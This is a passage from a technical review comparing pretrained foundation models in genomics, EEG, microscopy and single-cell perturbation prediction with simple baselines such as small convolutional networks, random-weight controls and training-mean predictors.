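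| Mouse transcription-factor binding (5) | 68.4 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 66.3 |
| Human splice sites (1) | 85.0 | 55.5 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| Coronavirus variants (1) | 71.0 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| All (28) | 66.9 | 46.0 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 |

Without pretraining, the U-Net beat DNABERT-2 by 11 points on average and ConvNova beat it by 15. Pretraining added 21 points to DNABERT-2 and almost nothing to the other two, which put DNABERT-2 ahead on this benchmark. DNABERT-2 seems to have learned from pretraining some of what the convolutional networks had by design.

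The size of the convolutional networks' lead depends on the mix of tasks. On splice sites, the unpretrained convolutional networks scored about the same as pretrained DNABERT-2. On promoters, the U-Net scored 3.8 points higher than DNABERT-2 and ConvNova 3.3 points lower. More than four-fifths of the U-Net's lead came from the two datasets of promoters with a TATA box. The motif itself may not explain that lead, since ConvNova scored only 56.2 on one of those datasets, where the U-Net scored 80.0. Gaps of three or four points are also hard to interpret, because Karpinsky and colleagues report one score per dataset with no spread across seeds, and Bo and colleagues saw scores vary by up to 5 points between seeds on similar tasks.

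The large gap is on the five datasets for human transcription-factor binding, where the better convolutional network scored 47 and DNABERT-2 scored 70. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Without these datasets, DNABERT-2's overall lead over unpretrained ConvNova shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.8 (66.2 against 64.4). A benchmark with two such datasets instead of five would have given a closer result.

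The tables may contain two errors. Four of ConvNova's ten histone scores are the same to two decimal places with and without pretraining, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks and may be a copying error. The virus column is labelled MCC, but GUE uses F1 for that task, as *HybriDNA* (2025) points out.

### Do other convolutional networks fail on the binding datasets?

The result on human transcription-factor binding is odd, because a convolution should be good at finding a protein's motif in a short stretch of DNA. In their conclusion, Karpinsky and colleagues list transcription-factor binding among the tasks that favour lightweight convolutional networks, although their own results contradict this.

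Other groups have done much better with convolutions. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) tests two small convolutional networks, without pretraining, whose internal representations lie in a curved space. Even much simpler methods beat a score of 47. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only k-mer counts, which are how often each string of k letters occurs, with k from 4 to 6. Its five binding datasets appear to be the same ones in the same order.

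| Model | Set 0 | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, pretrained and fine-tuned | 72.0 | 76.1 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 77.4 | 70.1 |
| Hyperbolic convolutional network (better of two) | 63.6 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 44.1 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
| k-mer counts (best k for each dataset) | 55.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 40.9 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ConvNova, not pretrained | 46.0 | 45.9 | 54.2 | 40.7 | 49.3 | 47.2 |

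The scores in the k-mer row are slightly too high, since the best k was picked after the results were in. Still, a convolutional network that scores below counts of short strings has probably not learned what it could. Karpinsky and colleagues followed DNABERT-2's fine-tuning protocol, which suits a model that starts from pretrained weights, and networks that start from random weights often need longer training. Short training can't be the whole explanation, because their pretrained convolutional networks did just as badly.

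The hyperbolic network cuts the gap from 23 points to about 6 and beats DNABERT-2 on one dataset. DNABERT-2 keeps a real lead on the other four, so pretraining may well help on these tasks, but by much less than the June 2026 comparison suggests.

The choice of convolutional network mattered in Xu and colleagues' comparison, and it matters on other tasks too. *HyCoSeq* (2026) compares an ordinary convolutional network with hyperbolic ones in ten categories of genomic task. The smaller hyperbolic design's average score was more than 14 points higher than the ordinary network's in three categories and 5 points lower in another.

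### Letters or tokens

Like most language models, DNABERT-2 splits its input into tokens, which are usually several letters long. It uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with the four DNA letters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of DNA, merges it into a new token, and repeats. DNABERT-2's 4,096 tokens make a sequence about five times shorter. This helps because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

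Zhou and colleagues chose BPE because the earlier alternatives had worse problems. One alternative cuts DNA into blocks of fixed length. With blocks of three, the sequence from the TATA example becomes GCT, ATA, AAG, GC. Adding one A at the front changes every token, giving AGC, TAT, AAA, GGC. Overlapping blocks avoid this but make the pretraining task too easy, because the neighbours of a hidden block contain most of its letters.

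BPE can still break up a motif. If the first three merges were CT, TA and AA, in that order, CTATAAA would become CT, A, TA, AA, while GTATAAA would become G, TA, TA, AA. Both sequences contain TATAAA, but the preceding letter changes how the motif is divided, and in the first case the motif's opening T is merged with the C before it. A filter that slides over tokens would have to learn each of these versions separately.

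Karpinsky and colleagues retrained their convolutional networks on BPE tokens, and the scores fell in five of the six task families. On splice sites, the U-Net dropped from 86.2 to 22.9 and ConvNova from 84.6 to 65.7. A splice site lies between two particular letters, so tokens several letters long obscure the exact position that the task depends on. The U-Net's score may have fallen more because it shrinks its input further. A sequence of 70 letters, the shortest in GUE, becomes about 14 tokens, and the U-Net then halves that number at each step. The exception was the virus task, with sequences of up to 1,000 letters, where both networks gained about two points. ConvNova also gained 12 points on one histone mark.

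With BPE tokens, even the pretrained U-Net averaged only 34.5, below the 46.0 of DNABERT-2 without pretraining, and ConvNova averaged 49.7. Much of the convolutional networks' advantage when learning from labels alone therefore came from reading single letters. Karpinsky and colleagues did not train DNABERT-2 on single letters, so it is unclear how much of its low score without pretraining was due to the transformer and how much to the tokens. *Genomic Foundationless Models*, which tests seven pretrained DNA models on 52 tasks, similarly reports that models that read single letters often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read k-mers or BPE tokens.

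### One-hot DNA against frozen representations

We can see more clearly what pretraining adds by keeping the convolutional network the same and changing only its input. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*. They trained the same kind of small convolutional network on one-hot DNA and on the frozen representations of four pretrained models: Nucleotide Transformer, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and their own version of GPN, which is itself convolutional. Their labels came from laboratory experiments in particular cell types, which are closer to what biologists want to predict than a general label such as "promoter".

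One task was to predict how strongly a 230-letter stretch of DNA drives a gene in liver or blood cancer cells. One-hot DNA gave better predictions than every pretrained representation except GPN's. The best model overall was a larger convolutional network trained from scratch on one-hot DNA. The pretrained models did about as well as that network when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned them instead of freezing them.

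On ten transcription-factor datasets, one-hot DNA again performed modestly better than the representations from DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer. This is further evidence that convolutional networks are not weak at predicting binding. Results were similar for RNA splicing and RNA-binding proteins. The pattern also held on a dataset of only 10,774 sequences, where pretraining should have helped more, although GPN did slightly better there.

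Tang and colleagues also ran a control on the binding tasks using the single vector with which many pretrained models summarize a whole sequence. A small feed-forward network given Nucleotide Transformer's summary vector did about as well as one given only the frequencies of the 16 possible pairs of adjacent letters, except on CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA. The summary vector apparently contained little information about motifs. A convolutional network given the full representation did considerably better, so that representation did contain motif information, but in a form no easier to use than the raw letters.

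The pretraining task may explain why large pretrained models don't beat convolutional networks on DNA tasks. Much of the human genome outside genes is close to random, so a model trained to fill in hidden letters is trained mostly on letters that can't be predicted from those nearby. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and finds that the models' predictions are uncertain and differ from one model to another.

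Most of the data splits in the experiments were random, which is a weakness because related sequences can end up in both the training and test sets. This may favour networks that learn directly from the DNA letters. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it changes their main conclusions.

### Do the rankings hold across tasks?

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 pretrained DNA models on 100 tasks in 13 categories, training a logistic regression probe on each frozen model. Six models came first in at least one category. GENERator-Eukaryote-3B led on promoters and three other categories, Nucleotide Transformer led on splice sites, and Enformer led on enhancers, regulatory elements and transcription-factor binding. With about ten labelled examples per task, the leader changed in eight of the 13 categories.

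Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and average score, but Ledneva and colleagues found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. Tokenisation had no consistent effect. In five matched pairs of transformers, the BPE and k-mer versions scored within 2 points of each other, while a model with single-letter tokens beat two BPE models by 3.3 and 3.8 points.

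Enformer's wins are the most relevant to convolutions because it combines convolutional layers with transformer layers. Its developers trained it to predict laboratory measurements of gene activity instead of hidden letters. On the binding tasks, which GENEB takes from GUE, its frozen representation scored 69.8, about the same as fully fine-tuned DNABERT-2. Either the architecture or the training data could explain this, and GENEB has no matched model that would separate them. It also has no small networks trained from scratch, so it can show that rankings among pretrained models depend on the task, but not where a task-specific baseline would rank.

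### Longer sequences and single mutations

Most of these tasks use sequences of at most 1,000 letters, yet some DNA elements control genes tens of thousands of letters away. Dilated convolutions can handle moderately long inputs. Bo and colleagues tested a pretrained ConvNova with 7.4 million weights on finding genes in sequences of 1,433 to 14,000 letters. It scored an MCC of 55, against 52 for GENA-LM, a transformer with 336 million weights, and 35 for HyenaDNA. There is less evidence about longer inputs. GENEB has few tasks that depend on interactions over more than 10,000 letters, and Ledneva and colleagues warn that it can't reveal the advantages of models built for long inputs.

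Predicting the effect of a single mutation is a different kind of problem because a model must give different answers for two nearly identical sequences. Tang and colleagues scored predictions by their correlation with the measured effects of mutations in four regulatory elements, three in liver cancer cells (HepG2) and one in blood cancer cells (K562). A perfect score would be 1.

| Model | Trained on | HepG2 | K562 |
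|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer, 2.5 billion weights, multispecies | Unlabelled DNA | 0.112 | 0.135 |
| GPN | Unlabelled DNA | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Small convolutional network on one-hot DNA | Measured activity of DNA stretches | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| Small convolutional network on GPN's representation | Unlabelled DNA, then measured activity | 0.332 | 0.437 |
| Larger convolutional network on one-hot DNA | Measured activity of DNA stretches | 0.485 | 0.601 |
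| Enformer | Many kinds of laboratory measurement | 0.510 | 0.685 |

The comparison is uneven because the first two models had no labels. Still, it shows that learning to fill in hidden letters gave them very little ability to predict these effects, while a small network trained on a modest number of relevant measurements predicted them much better. *DART-Eval* likewise reports that DNA language models do particularly poorly at predicting the effects of sequence changes, and fall well short of supervised models trained from scratch.

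Results for other kinds of mutation are more mixed. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (2025) finds general-purpose DNA models competitive at identifying disease-causing variants, but weaker than specialised models at predicting gene expression and identifying the variants that affect it. *Genomic Foundationless Models*, however, reports that the models it tested were not very sensitive to clinically relevant mutations. The strongest specialised models here are also too large to count as simple baselines. Enformer is a large network trained on data from a huge collection of experiments, so its success supports pretraining on measurements as much as it supports convolution.

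## How much of a pretrained model's score is due to its pretraining?

The random-initialisation control shows how much pretraining contributed to a score because it changes only the model's weights. A comparison with a small task-specific network can't show this. In studies of time series, microscopy and EEG, frozen networks with random weights often score within a few points of the pretrained versions, and sometimes higher. The gain from pretraining depends on the task and on whether researchers freeze or fine-tune the network.

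### Why untrained networks give useful features

Random weights preserve much of the information in the input. Suppose a recording is a list of 100,000 numbers, and a researcher replaces it with a shorter list in which each entry is a weighted sum of the originals, with weights drawn at random. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), such a random projection roughly preserves the distances between recordings if the new list is long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of recordings and doesn't depend on the length of the original lists. For 1,000 recordings, 2,200 suitably scaled random sums will keep all of the roughly 500,000 squared distances within 20% of their original values, with a probability of over 99%.

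A projection alone gives a linear readout nothing new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original numbers. The nonlinear steps in a network change this. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the two inputs reproduces the label. Now add a feature with arbitrary weights, f = max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.8):

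| x₁ | x₂ | f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The weighted sum (4/3)x₁ + x₂ − (10/3)f equals the label in every row, although nobody trained f. Some random features, such as one that is zero for all four inputs, would be useless here, but a network with hundreds of random features probably contains some that help. Finding them still requires training the readout on labelled examples.

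Part of the score also comes from the architecture. A convolution with random weights lets some frequencies through more than others. Squaring its output and averaging over time gives a rough measure of the signal's power at those frequencies, wherever in the recording they occur. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) showed something similar for images. Some networks that combine convolution with pooling, which summarises the outputs at neighbouring positions, are sensitive to frequency and insensitive to position even before training. Specialists have long used power in frequency bands as a feature for EEG, so an untrained network of this kind already computes something close to it.

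ROCKET (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2020) is a practical method for classifying time series with random convolutions. It draws 10,000 kernels at random, with lengths of 7, 9 or 11 and random dilations, and never trains them. It keeps two numbers from each kernel. The largest output shows how well the best-matching stretch of the series fits the kernel, and the share of outputs above zero shows how much of the series fits. A linear classifier then learns the task from these 20,000 numbers.

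Wieting and Kiela (2019) had already tested random sentence encoders in *No Training Required*. They passed pretrained word vectors through networks with random weights and found that trained sentence encoders outperformed these networks by surprisingly little. Only the encoder was random, so their result isn't evidence against pretraining the word vectors.

### Small average gains in time series

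In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (October 2026), Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested seven released models from four families. They froze each model and five randomly initialised copies of it, then trained two linear and two nonlinear types of classifier on the representations. The tasks came from the UEA archive, which has 30 classification datasets with several channels each. For each model, 26 or 27 of the datasets were usable.

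| Model | Pretrained, accuracy % | Random weights, accuracy % | Mean gain, points | Datasets where pretraining won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 70.3 | 68.0 | 2.3 | 21 / 4 |
| MOMENT-Base | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 | 17 / 9 |
| MOMENT-Large | 70.2 | 68.4 | 1.8 | 16 / 10 |
| Mantis | 72.8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 18 / 7 |
| MantisV2 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 2.6 | 16 / 10 |
| UniTS | 65.1 | 62.8 | 2.2 | 18 / 8 |
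| NuTime | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.2 | 21 / 5 |

All seven models had higher mean accuracy with pretrained weights than with random weights, by 2.6 points on average. Random weights already gave 66.4%, so pretraining removed about one error in thirteen. After a correction for testing seven models, only NuTime's gain was statistically significant. The other six results are weak evidence that pretraining doesn't help those models, because 26 datasets are too few to reliably detect a two-point gain when results vary this much.

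Pretraining had much larger effects on some datasets than the averages suggest, in both directions. On JapaneseVowels, where the task is to identify a speaker, it raised Mantis from 79.4% to 97.3%. On HandMovementDirection, a four-way task using magnetic recordings of brain activity, it lowered MOMENT-Small from 48.8% to 27.0%, which is hardly better than guessing. A few losses of this size explain why MOMENT-Small's mean gain is so uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 5.5 points) even though pretraining helped it on 21 of 26 datasets.

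ROCKET averaged 75.4% on the 24 datasets that every method completed, compared with 73.1% for Mantis, the best pretrained model. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mantis because its score is an average over four classifiers, some of which may suit it badly. Even so, random features designed for time series, such as ROCKET's, can compete with the representations of a large pretrained model.

### In microscopy, it depends on the task

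In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) ran untrained networks on several microscopy benchmarks. For one of them, RxRx3-core, biologists switched off 736 genes one at a time and photographed the cells. A model turns the photographs into one profile per gene, and the score is the share of known gene relationships that appear among the 5% most similar pairs of profiles.

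Untrained vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, did about as well here as pretrained ones and as OpenPhenom, a model pretrained on cell images. A single layer of random filters was competitive with the best of them, and simple statistics of pixel brightness were enough to get much of the score. The pretrained and untrained transformers also ranked the 270,000 gene pairs in similar orders, so they were probably using the same cues.

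The benchmark can separate some pretrained models from random weights. Two larger models, which the company Recursion had pretrained on its own private cell images, reached about 1.5 times the recall of the other models. (One of the paper's authors works for a Recursion laboratory.) The ties are therefore at least partly due to the weakness of the public models. Svatko and colleagues had only the private models' representations of this one dataset, so they couldn't check whether the advantage holds elsewhere.

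On another benchmark, JUMP-CP, a model has to match images of cells treated with the same compound. Pretrained models did better overall than untrained networks, but results differed greatly among the eight compounds. Untrained networks recognised one compound almost as well as pretrained models did, no model could recognise a couple of others, and at least one was reliably recognisable only with pretraining. The average gain from pretraining therefore depends on which compounds the benchmark includes.

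For tissue, the task was to predict the activity of 50 genes from a stained slide. Svatko and colleagues added a baseline that sees only where the cells are. It marks the centre of every cell nucleus, joins each one to its five nearest neighbours and discards the original image. They also tried giving the predictor nothing but the number of cells. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity, for the best model of each kind:

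| Input and training | Kidney | Prostate | Skin | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, random weights | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Whole image, pretrained on other kinds of image | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Whole image, pretrained on tissue | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Cell positions only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Number of cells only | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Pretraining on tissue images helped in all four cancers and doubled the correlation in skin cancer. On prostate and colon, though, cell positions alone did nearly as well as models pretrained on other kinds of image, and simply counting the cells gave almost all of that score. The count also beat the best random network on three of the four cancers. A random-initialisation control can therefore miss an easy cue, because a model can beat its random copy by learning to count cells. The prostate, skin and colon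 data come from only two patients each, so the differences between cancers may not replicate.

### Six EEG models with frozen weights

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, also from October 2026, uses both a random-initialisation control and a classical baseline. Jeon, Cho and Suh tested five released EEG models and one of their own. Their band-power baseline is a logistic regression whose only inputs are the logarithms of each channel's power in five frequency bands between 0.5 and 75 Hz. They froze each model, trained a linear probe on each of several layers, and reported the result from the layer with the best validation score.

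The table shows the four tasks chosen to avoid overlap with a hospital archive used to pretrain most of the models. Each cell gives the score with pretrained weights, then with random ones. The P300 is a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something they were watching for. In motor imagery, the model must identify which of four movements a person is imagining.

| Model | P300 (AUROC) | Sleep, 5 stages (balanced accuracy) | Emotion, 8 kinds (F1) | Motor imagery (accuracy) |
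|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.768 / 0.703 | 0.596 / 0.461 | 0.165 / 0.139 | 0.344 / 0.288 |
| LaBraM | 0.742 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.479 | 0.168 / 0.136 | 0.354 / 0.301 |
| EEGPT | 0.588 / 0.641 | 0.552 / 0.584 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.278 / 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.615 / 0.568 | 0.568 / 0.593 | 0.165 / 0.174 | 0.316 / 0.344 |
| LuMamba | 0.628 / 0.581 | 0.565 / 0.601 | 0.162 / 0.167 | not run |
| The team's own model | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.366 / 0.360 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.370 / 0.365 |
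| Band power | 0.59 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.51–0.52 |

Random weights matched or beat pretraining for three of the six models on sleep, three of six on emotion, two of five on motor imagery and one of six on P300. These counts overstate how well random weights did. On emotion, the three models scored only 0.003 to 0.008 lower with pretraining, while two random draws of the same control differ by 0.030 on average. On sleep, the three models scored 0.024 to 0.035 lower, which is about as much as two draws differ. Pretraining clearly helped CBraMod on sleep, where its gain of 0.135 was much larger than the difference between draws. EEGPT scored 0.100 lower with pretraining on motor imagery, which is also too much for the random draw to explain.

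Five of the six models beat band power on sleep, but the random copies of three of those five scored even higher. On emotion, band power beat every model, and no method was far above the chance level of 0.125. Each example was a single five-second window, which may be too short to recognise an emotion, so this task provides little evidence about pretraining. On motor imagery, the best frozen pretrained model reached 0.370, while band power reached about 0.515 and EEGNet, a compact convolutional network trained from scratch, reached 0.552. All of them used the same windows, so short windows don't explain the pretrained models' lower scores.

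The filters at the front of the team's own model should have covered 2 to 100 Hz, but a programming error in their scaling made them pass almost nothing above 1 Hz. Imagined movement mainly changes the rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz, so the model received very little of the relevant signal. It still had the highest motor-imagery score of the five pretrained models, so the other four, when frozen, apparently make very little of those rhythms available to a linear probe.

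Longer windows might have changed some of these results, because specialists normally score sleep in thirty-second stretches and CBraMod's developers pretrained it on windows of that length. Reducing the number of labels rarely made pretraining noticeably more helpful, at least on three other datasets. When Jeon, Cho and Suh cut the training labels to 10%, the gap between pretrained and random weights grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 cases, and the pretrained weights were ahead in only two of those.

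### Choosing the layer on test data

Researchers who probe several layers often report the best one. If they pick it by test score, they are reporting the highest of several noisy numbers. Suppose twelve layers are equally good, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be 3.3 points too high on average. Real layers tend to make similar errors, which reduces the bias.

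Jeon, Cho and Suh compared choosing a layer by test score with choosing it by validation score. They tested six models on three datasets, with both pretrained and random weights, for a total of 36 cases. Choosing by test score gave results 0.034 higher on average and 0.191 higher in the most extreme case. In nine cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the final layer when chosen by test score but did worse than it when chosen by validation score.

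Choosing on test scores also favours pretrained models. The individual differences average 0.047 for pretrained weights and 0.021 for random ones, so choosing this way would have inflated the apparent gain from pretraining by about 0.026, which is as large as the average gain in the time-series study.

Most of the effect comes from APAVA, an Alzheimer's disease dataset with only four people in its test set. The average difference was 0.075 on APAVA, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on the two motor-imagery datasets. Some of the APAVA difference may not be inflation, because the dataset has only 157 validation windows. With so few, selecting a layer by validation score may sometimes produce one that really is worse.

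### Frozen quality, fine-tuning gain and best performance

A frozen probe measures how good the pretrained representation is, while the fine-tuning gain over the from-scratch control measures how useful the pretrained weights are as a starting point. Neither tells a practitioner the best score that a model can reach when someone tunes its training specially. Three cases from the EEG evaluation show how far apart these quantities can be:

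| Model and dataset | Frozen gain from pretraining | Fine-tuning gain from pretraining | Fine-tuned score, shared learning rate | Fine-tuned score, learning rate chosen for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, Lee2019 (motor imagery) | +0.016 | +0.237 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| CBraMod, BCI IV 2a (motor imagery) | +0.009 | +0.052 | 0.363 | 0.440 |
| LUNA, APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | +0.011 | −0.290 | 0.724 | 0.805 |

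The last two columns come from a single seed. The frozen gains are all close to zero, but the fine-tuning gains range from very good to very bad. On Lee2019, pretraining made fine-tuning work for CBraMod, which averaged 0.848 from pretrained weights and about 0.61 from random weights. Judged by a frozen probe alone, the same pretraining would look almost worthless. EEGNet, a small network, reached 0.796 from scratch on the same data, so pretrained CBraMod beat it by much less than it beat CBraMod trained from random weights. Pretraining probably made up for the difficulty of training a large architecture on about 2,000 labelled windows.

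On APAVA, LUNA did worse when trained from its pretrained weights than from random ones, even though its frozen representation was no worse than a random one. In the main experiment, the random copy had a learning rate ten times higher, which could have explained the gap. But the pretrained copy still scored between 0.124 and 0.287 lower when both used the same learning rate.

Fine-tuning from pretrained weights gave a higher average score in 23 of the 30 pairs of model and dataset. Only five of the gains were more than twice their seed spread, as was one loss, LUNA's. This threshold is strict, and a gain that doesn't meet it may still be real. Because most of the differences were positive and the average gain over all 30 pairs was about 0.03, pretraining probably helps a little. Single runs are nearly useless for measuring this effect. On one dataset, LaBraM appeared to lose 0.060 from pretraining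 with one seed, but gained 0.059 on average over five.

Most of these results come from one shared training schedule. When Jeon, Cho and Suh selected the learning rate for 15 of the pairs from three options, scores rose by 0.031 on average, about as much as pretraining had added. The scores from the shared schedule are therefore rough lower bounds on what each model can achieve, and they don't reliably rank the models at their best.

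The average could also be different with other models. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues fine-tuned REVE, the strongest model in their own benchmark, on five datasets. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the labels. Pretrained REVE led its randomly initialized copy by 0.176 when frozen and by 0.165 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method can also change how much pretraining seems to help. With only 32 labels per class, the lead was 0.209 when frozen, 0.128 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.212 after training the output layer first and then the whole network.

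### What EEG pretraining learns

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also ran the frozen comparison on a much larger scale, with 23 model configurations and 34 datasets. They repeated it with classical features, such as power spectra and the correlations between channels, added to both the pretrained and the random representations. These are the average kappas for the five main kinds of task:

| Task | Random weights | Pretrained weights | Random weights plus classical features | Pretrained weights plus classical features |
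|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.269 | 0.431 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Clinical diagnosis and events | 0.258 | 0.363 | 0.511 | 0.514 |
| Responses to flickering lights | 0.120 | 0.175 | 0.387 | 0.389 |
| Motor imagery | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.220 | 0.221 |
| Responses to single events, such as the P300 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Pretraining helped considerably with sleep and clinical EEG, and hardly at all with motor imagery or responses to single events. Once the classifiers had the classical features, pretraining added at most 0.007 on average to any of the five. A few models still gained more, including REVE, which gained 0.066 on responses to single events.

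Pretrained models may therefore be learning much the same information that the classical features capture. To test this, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pretrained a small version of REVE on altered recordings. They broke each four-second window into sine waves of different frequencies and shifted the phase of each wave by a random amount, which was the same for every channel. This preserves the power at each frequency and the relations between channels, but scrambles the shape of the signal and the timing of events. Other altered versions of the recordings preserved less. They froze each model and tested it on six sets of real recordings.

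| Pretraining data | What it preserves | Average kappa on real EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Real EEG | Everything | 0.347 |
| Scrambled, same shifts in all channels | Power at each frequency, relations between channels | 0.349 |
| Scrambled, different shifts in each channel | Power at each frequency | 0.283 |
| Noise with matching correlations between channels | Covariance of the channels | 0.262 |
| Independent noise | Mean and variance of each channel | 0.154 |
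| None (random weights) | Nothing | 0.146 |

Pretraining on scrambled EEG worked as well as pretraining on real EEG. This shows that spectra and relations between channels are enough to produce the whole average gain, although a model pretrained on real EEG may also use other information. The 23 published models also kept their gains when tested on recordings scrambled in the same way.

The same scrambling also shows which tasks depend on the information it removes. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained and tested EEGNet on scrambled recordings, its kappa changed by less than 0.03 on sleep, clinical EEG and responses to flickering lights. On responses to single events it fell from 0.341 to zero, and on two motor-imagery datasets it fell from 0.440 to 0.168 and from 0.395 to 0.075. Pretraining could do without the information that scrambling removes, and it helped least on the tasks that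 depend on that information.

A further experiment suggests that the pretraining objective is largely to blame. REVE is pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained the small REVE this way on the target recordings themselves, it reached a kappa of only 0.074 on motor imagery and 0.005 on responses to single events. Adding a small term for predicting the labels raised these to 0.367 and 0.277 while increasing the reconstruction error by less than 1%. When they then removed the labels and continued with reconstruction alone, the scores fell to 0.146 and 0.013. The recordings contained the information these tasks need, and the network could represent it, but training on reconstruction alone did not preserve it. The largest model they pretrained had 69 million weights, so a much larger one might behave differently.

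## Why can the training average beat a model of gene perturbation?

Nearly all the baselines so far learned something from their inputs, but in single-cell biology, pretrained models have also lost to a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data, whatever the input. These models try to predict how a cell changes when biologists switch one of its genes off or on. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether the models or the metrics are to blame.

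### The task and four baselines

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use CRISPR to repress or activate chosen genes and count the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each cell. Researchers usually take logarithms of the counts and average them over the cells with the same perturbation, which gives one profile per perturbation, with a number for every measured gene. A model learns from the profiles of some perturbations and predicts the profiles of others. With good enough predictions, biologists could screen millions of perturbations on a computer before trying any in the laboratory.

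Let y_∅ be the average profile of control cells, which have no perturbed gene, and let y_A be the profile after perturbing gene A. The simple baselines are:

| Baseline | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No change | ŷ = y_∅ |
| Training mean | ŷ = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N) / N, over the N training perturbations |
| Additive, for a pair of genes | ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_∅ |
| Linear model | ŷ_A = G W p_A + b |

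The no-change and mean baselines do not use information about which gene the biologists perturbed. The additive baseline adds the effects of the two single perturbations. The profiles are logarithms, so if perturbing A doubles a gene's expression and perturbing B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase for the pair.

The linear model starts from the training mean, b, and adds a correction that depends on the perturbed gene. G contains a short list of numbers for each measured gene, p_A is the same kind of list for the perturbed gene, and W is a matrix of weights fitted to the training data. In the simplest version, the numbers in G and p_A come from the training profiles. If two genes rise and fall together across the training perturbations, the model predicts similar effects from perturbing either one.

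### Seven deep models against the baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five pretrained models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. Such models are pretrained on expression data from millions of cells. The paper also tested two other deep networks, CPA and GEARS. GEARS uses the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions, to relate unfamiliar genes to familiar ones.

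To test predictions for pairs of genes, the team used a dataset from Norman and colleagues, who activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in K562 blood cancer cells. The team trained the models on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the other 62 pairs. The main metric was the distance between the predicted and measured profiles over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Over five random splits, every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs. Other metrics and sets of genes gave the same result.

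The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where the joint effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No deep model found them better than the no-change baseline, though a deep model might be expected to do well here. The no-change baseline can find some interactions because, when two genes have strong separate effects, predicting no change means predicting that their joint effect is smaller than the sum. This is the most common type of interaction in the data, and the deep models mostly predicted it too. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't vary across perturbations.

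To test predictions for single genes absent from training, the team used three datasets: one by Adamson and colleagues and two by Replogle and colleagues, one in K562 cells and one in RPE1 cells. They left out CPA, which isn't designed for this task, and scFoundation, which needs genes that most of these datasets lack. None of the remaining deep models consistently beat the training mean or the linear model.

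Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in pretraining on ordinary cells. This pretraining added little, because the model beat the training mean but did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. Pretraining on perturbation data did help. A linear model whose descriptions of the perturbed genes came from perturbations in the other cell line consistently beat the other methods.

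The team ran the models mostly with default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data. More tuning might have helped, although the team asked each model's developers to review the code. The scGPT paper's own comparison was also flawed, because its linear baseline appears to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation, which made it much weaker than a linear model needs to be.

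### The training mean against scGPT

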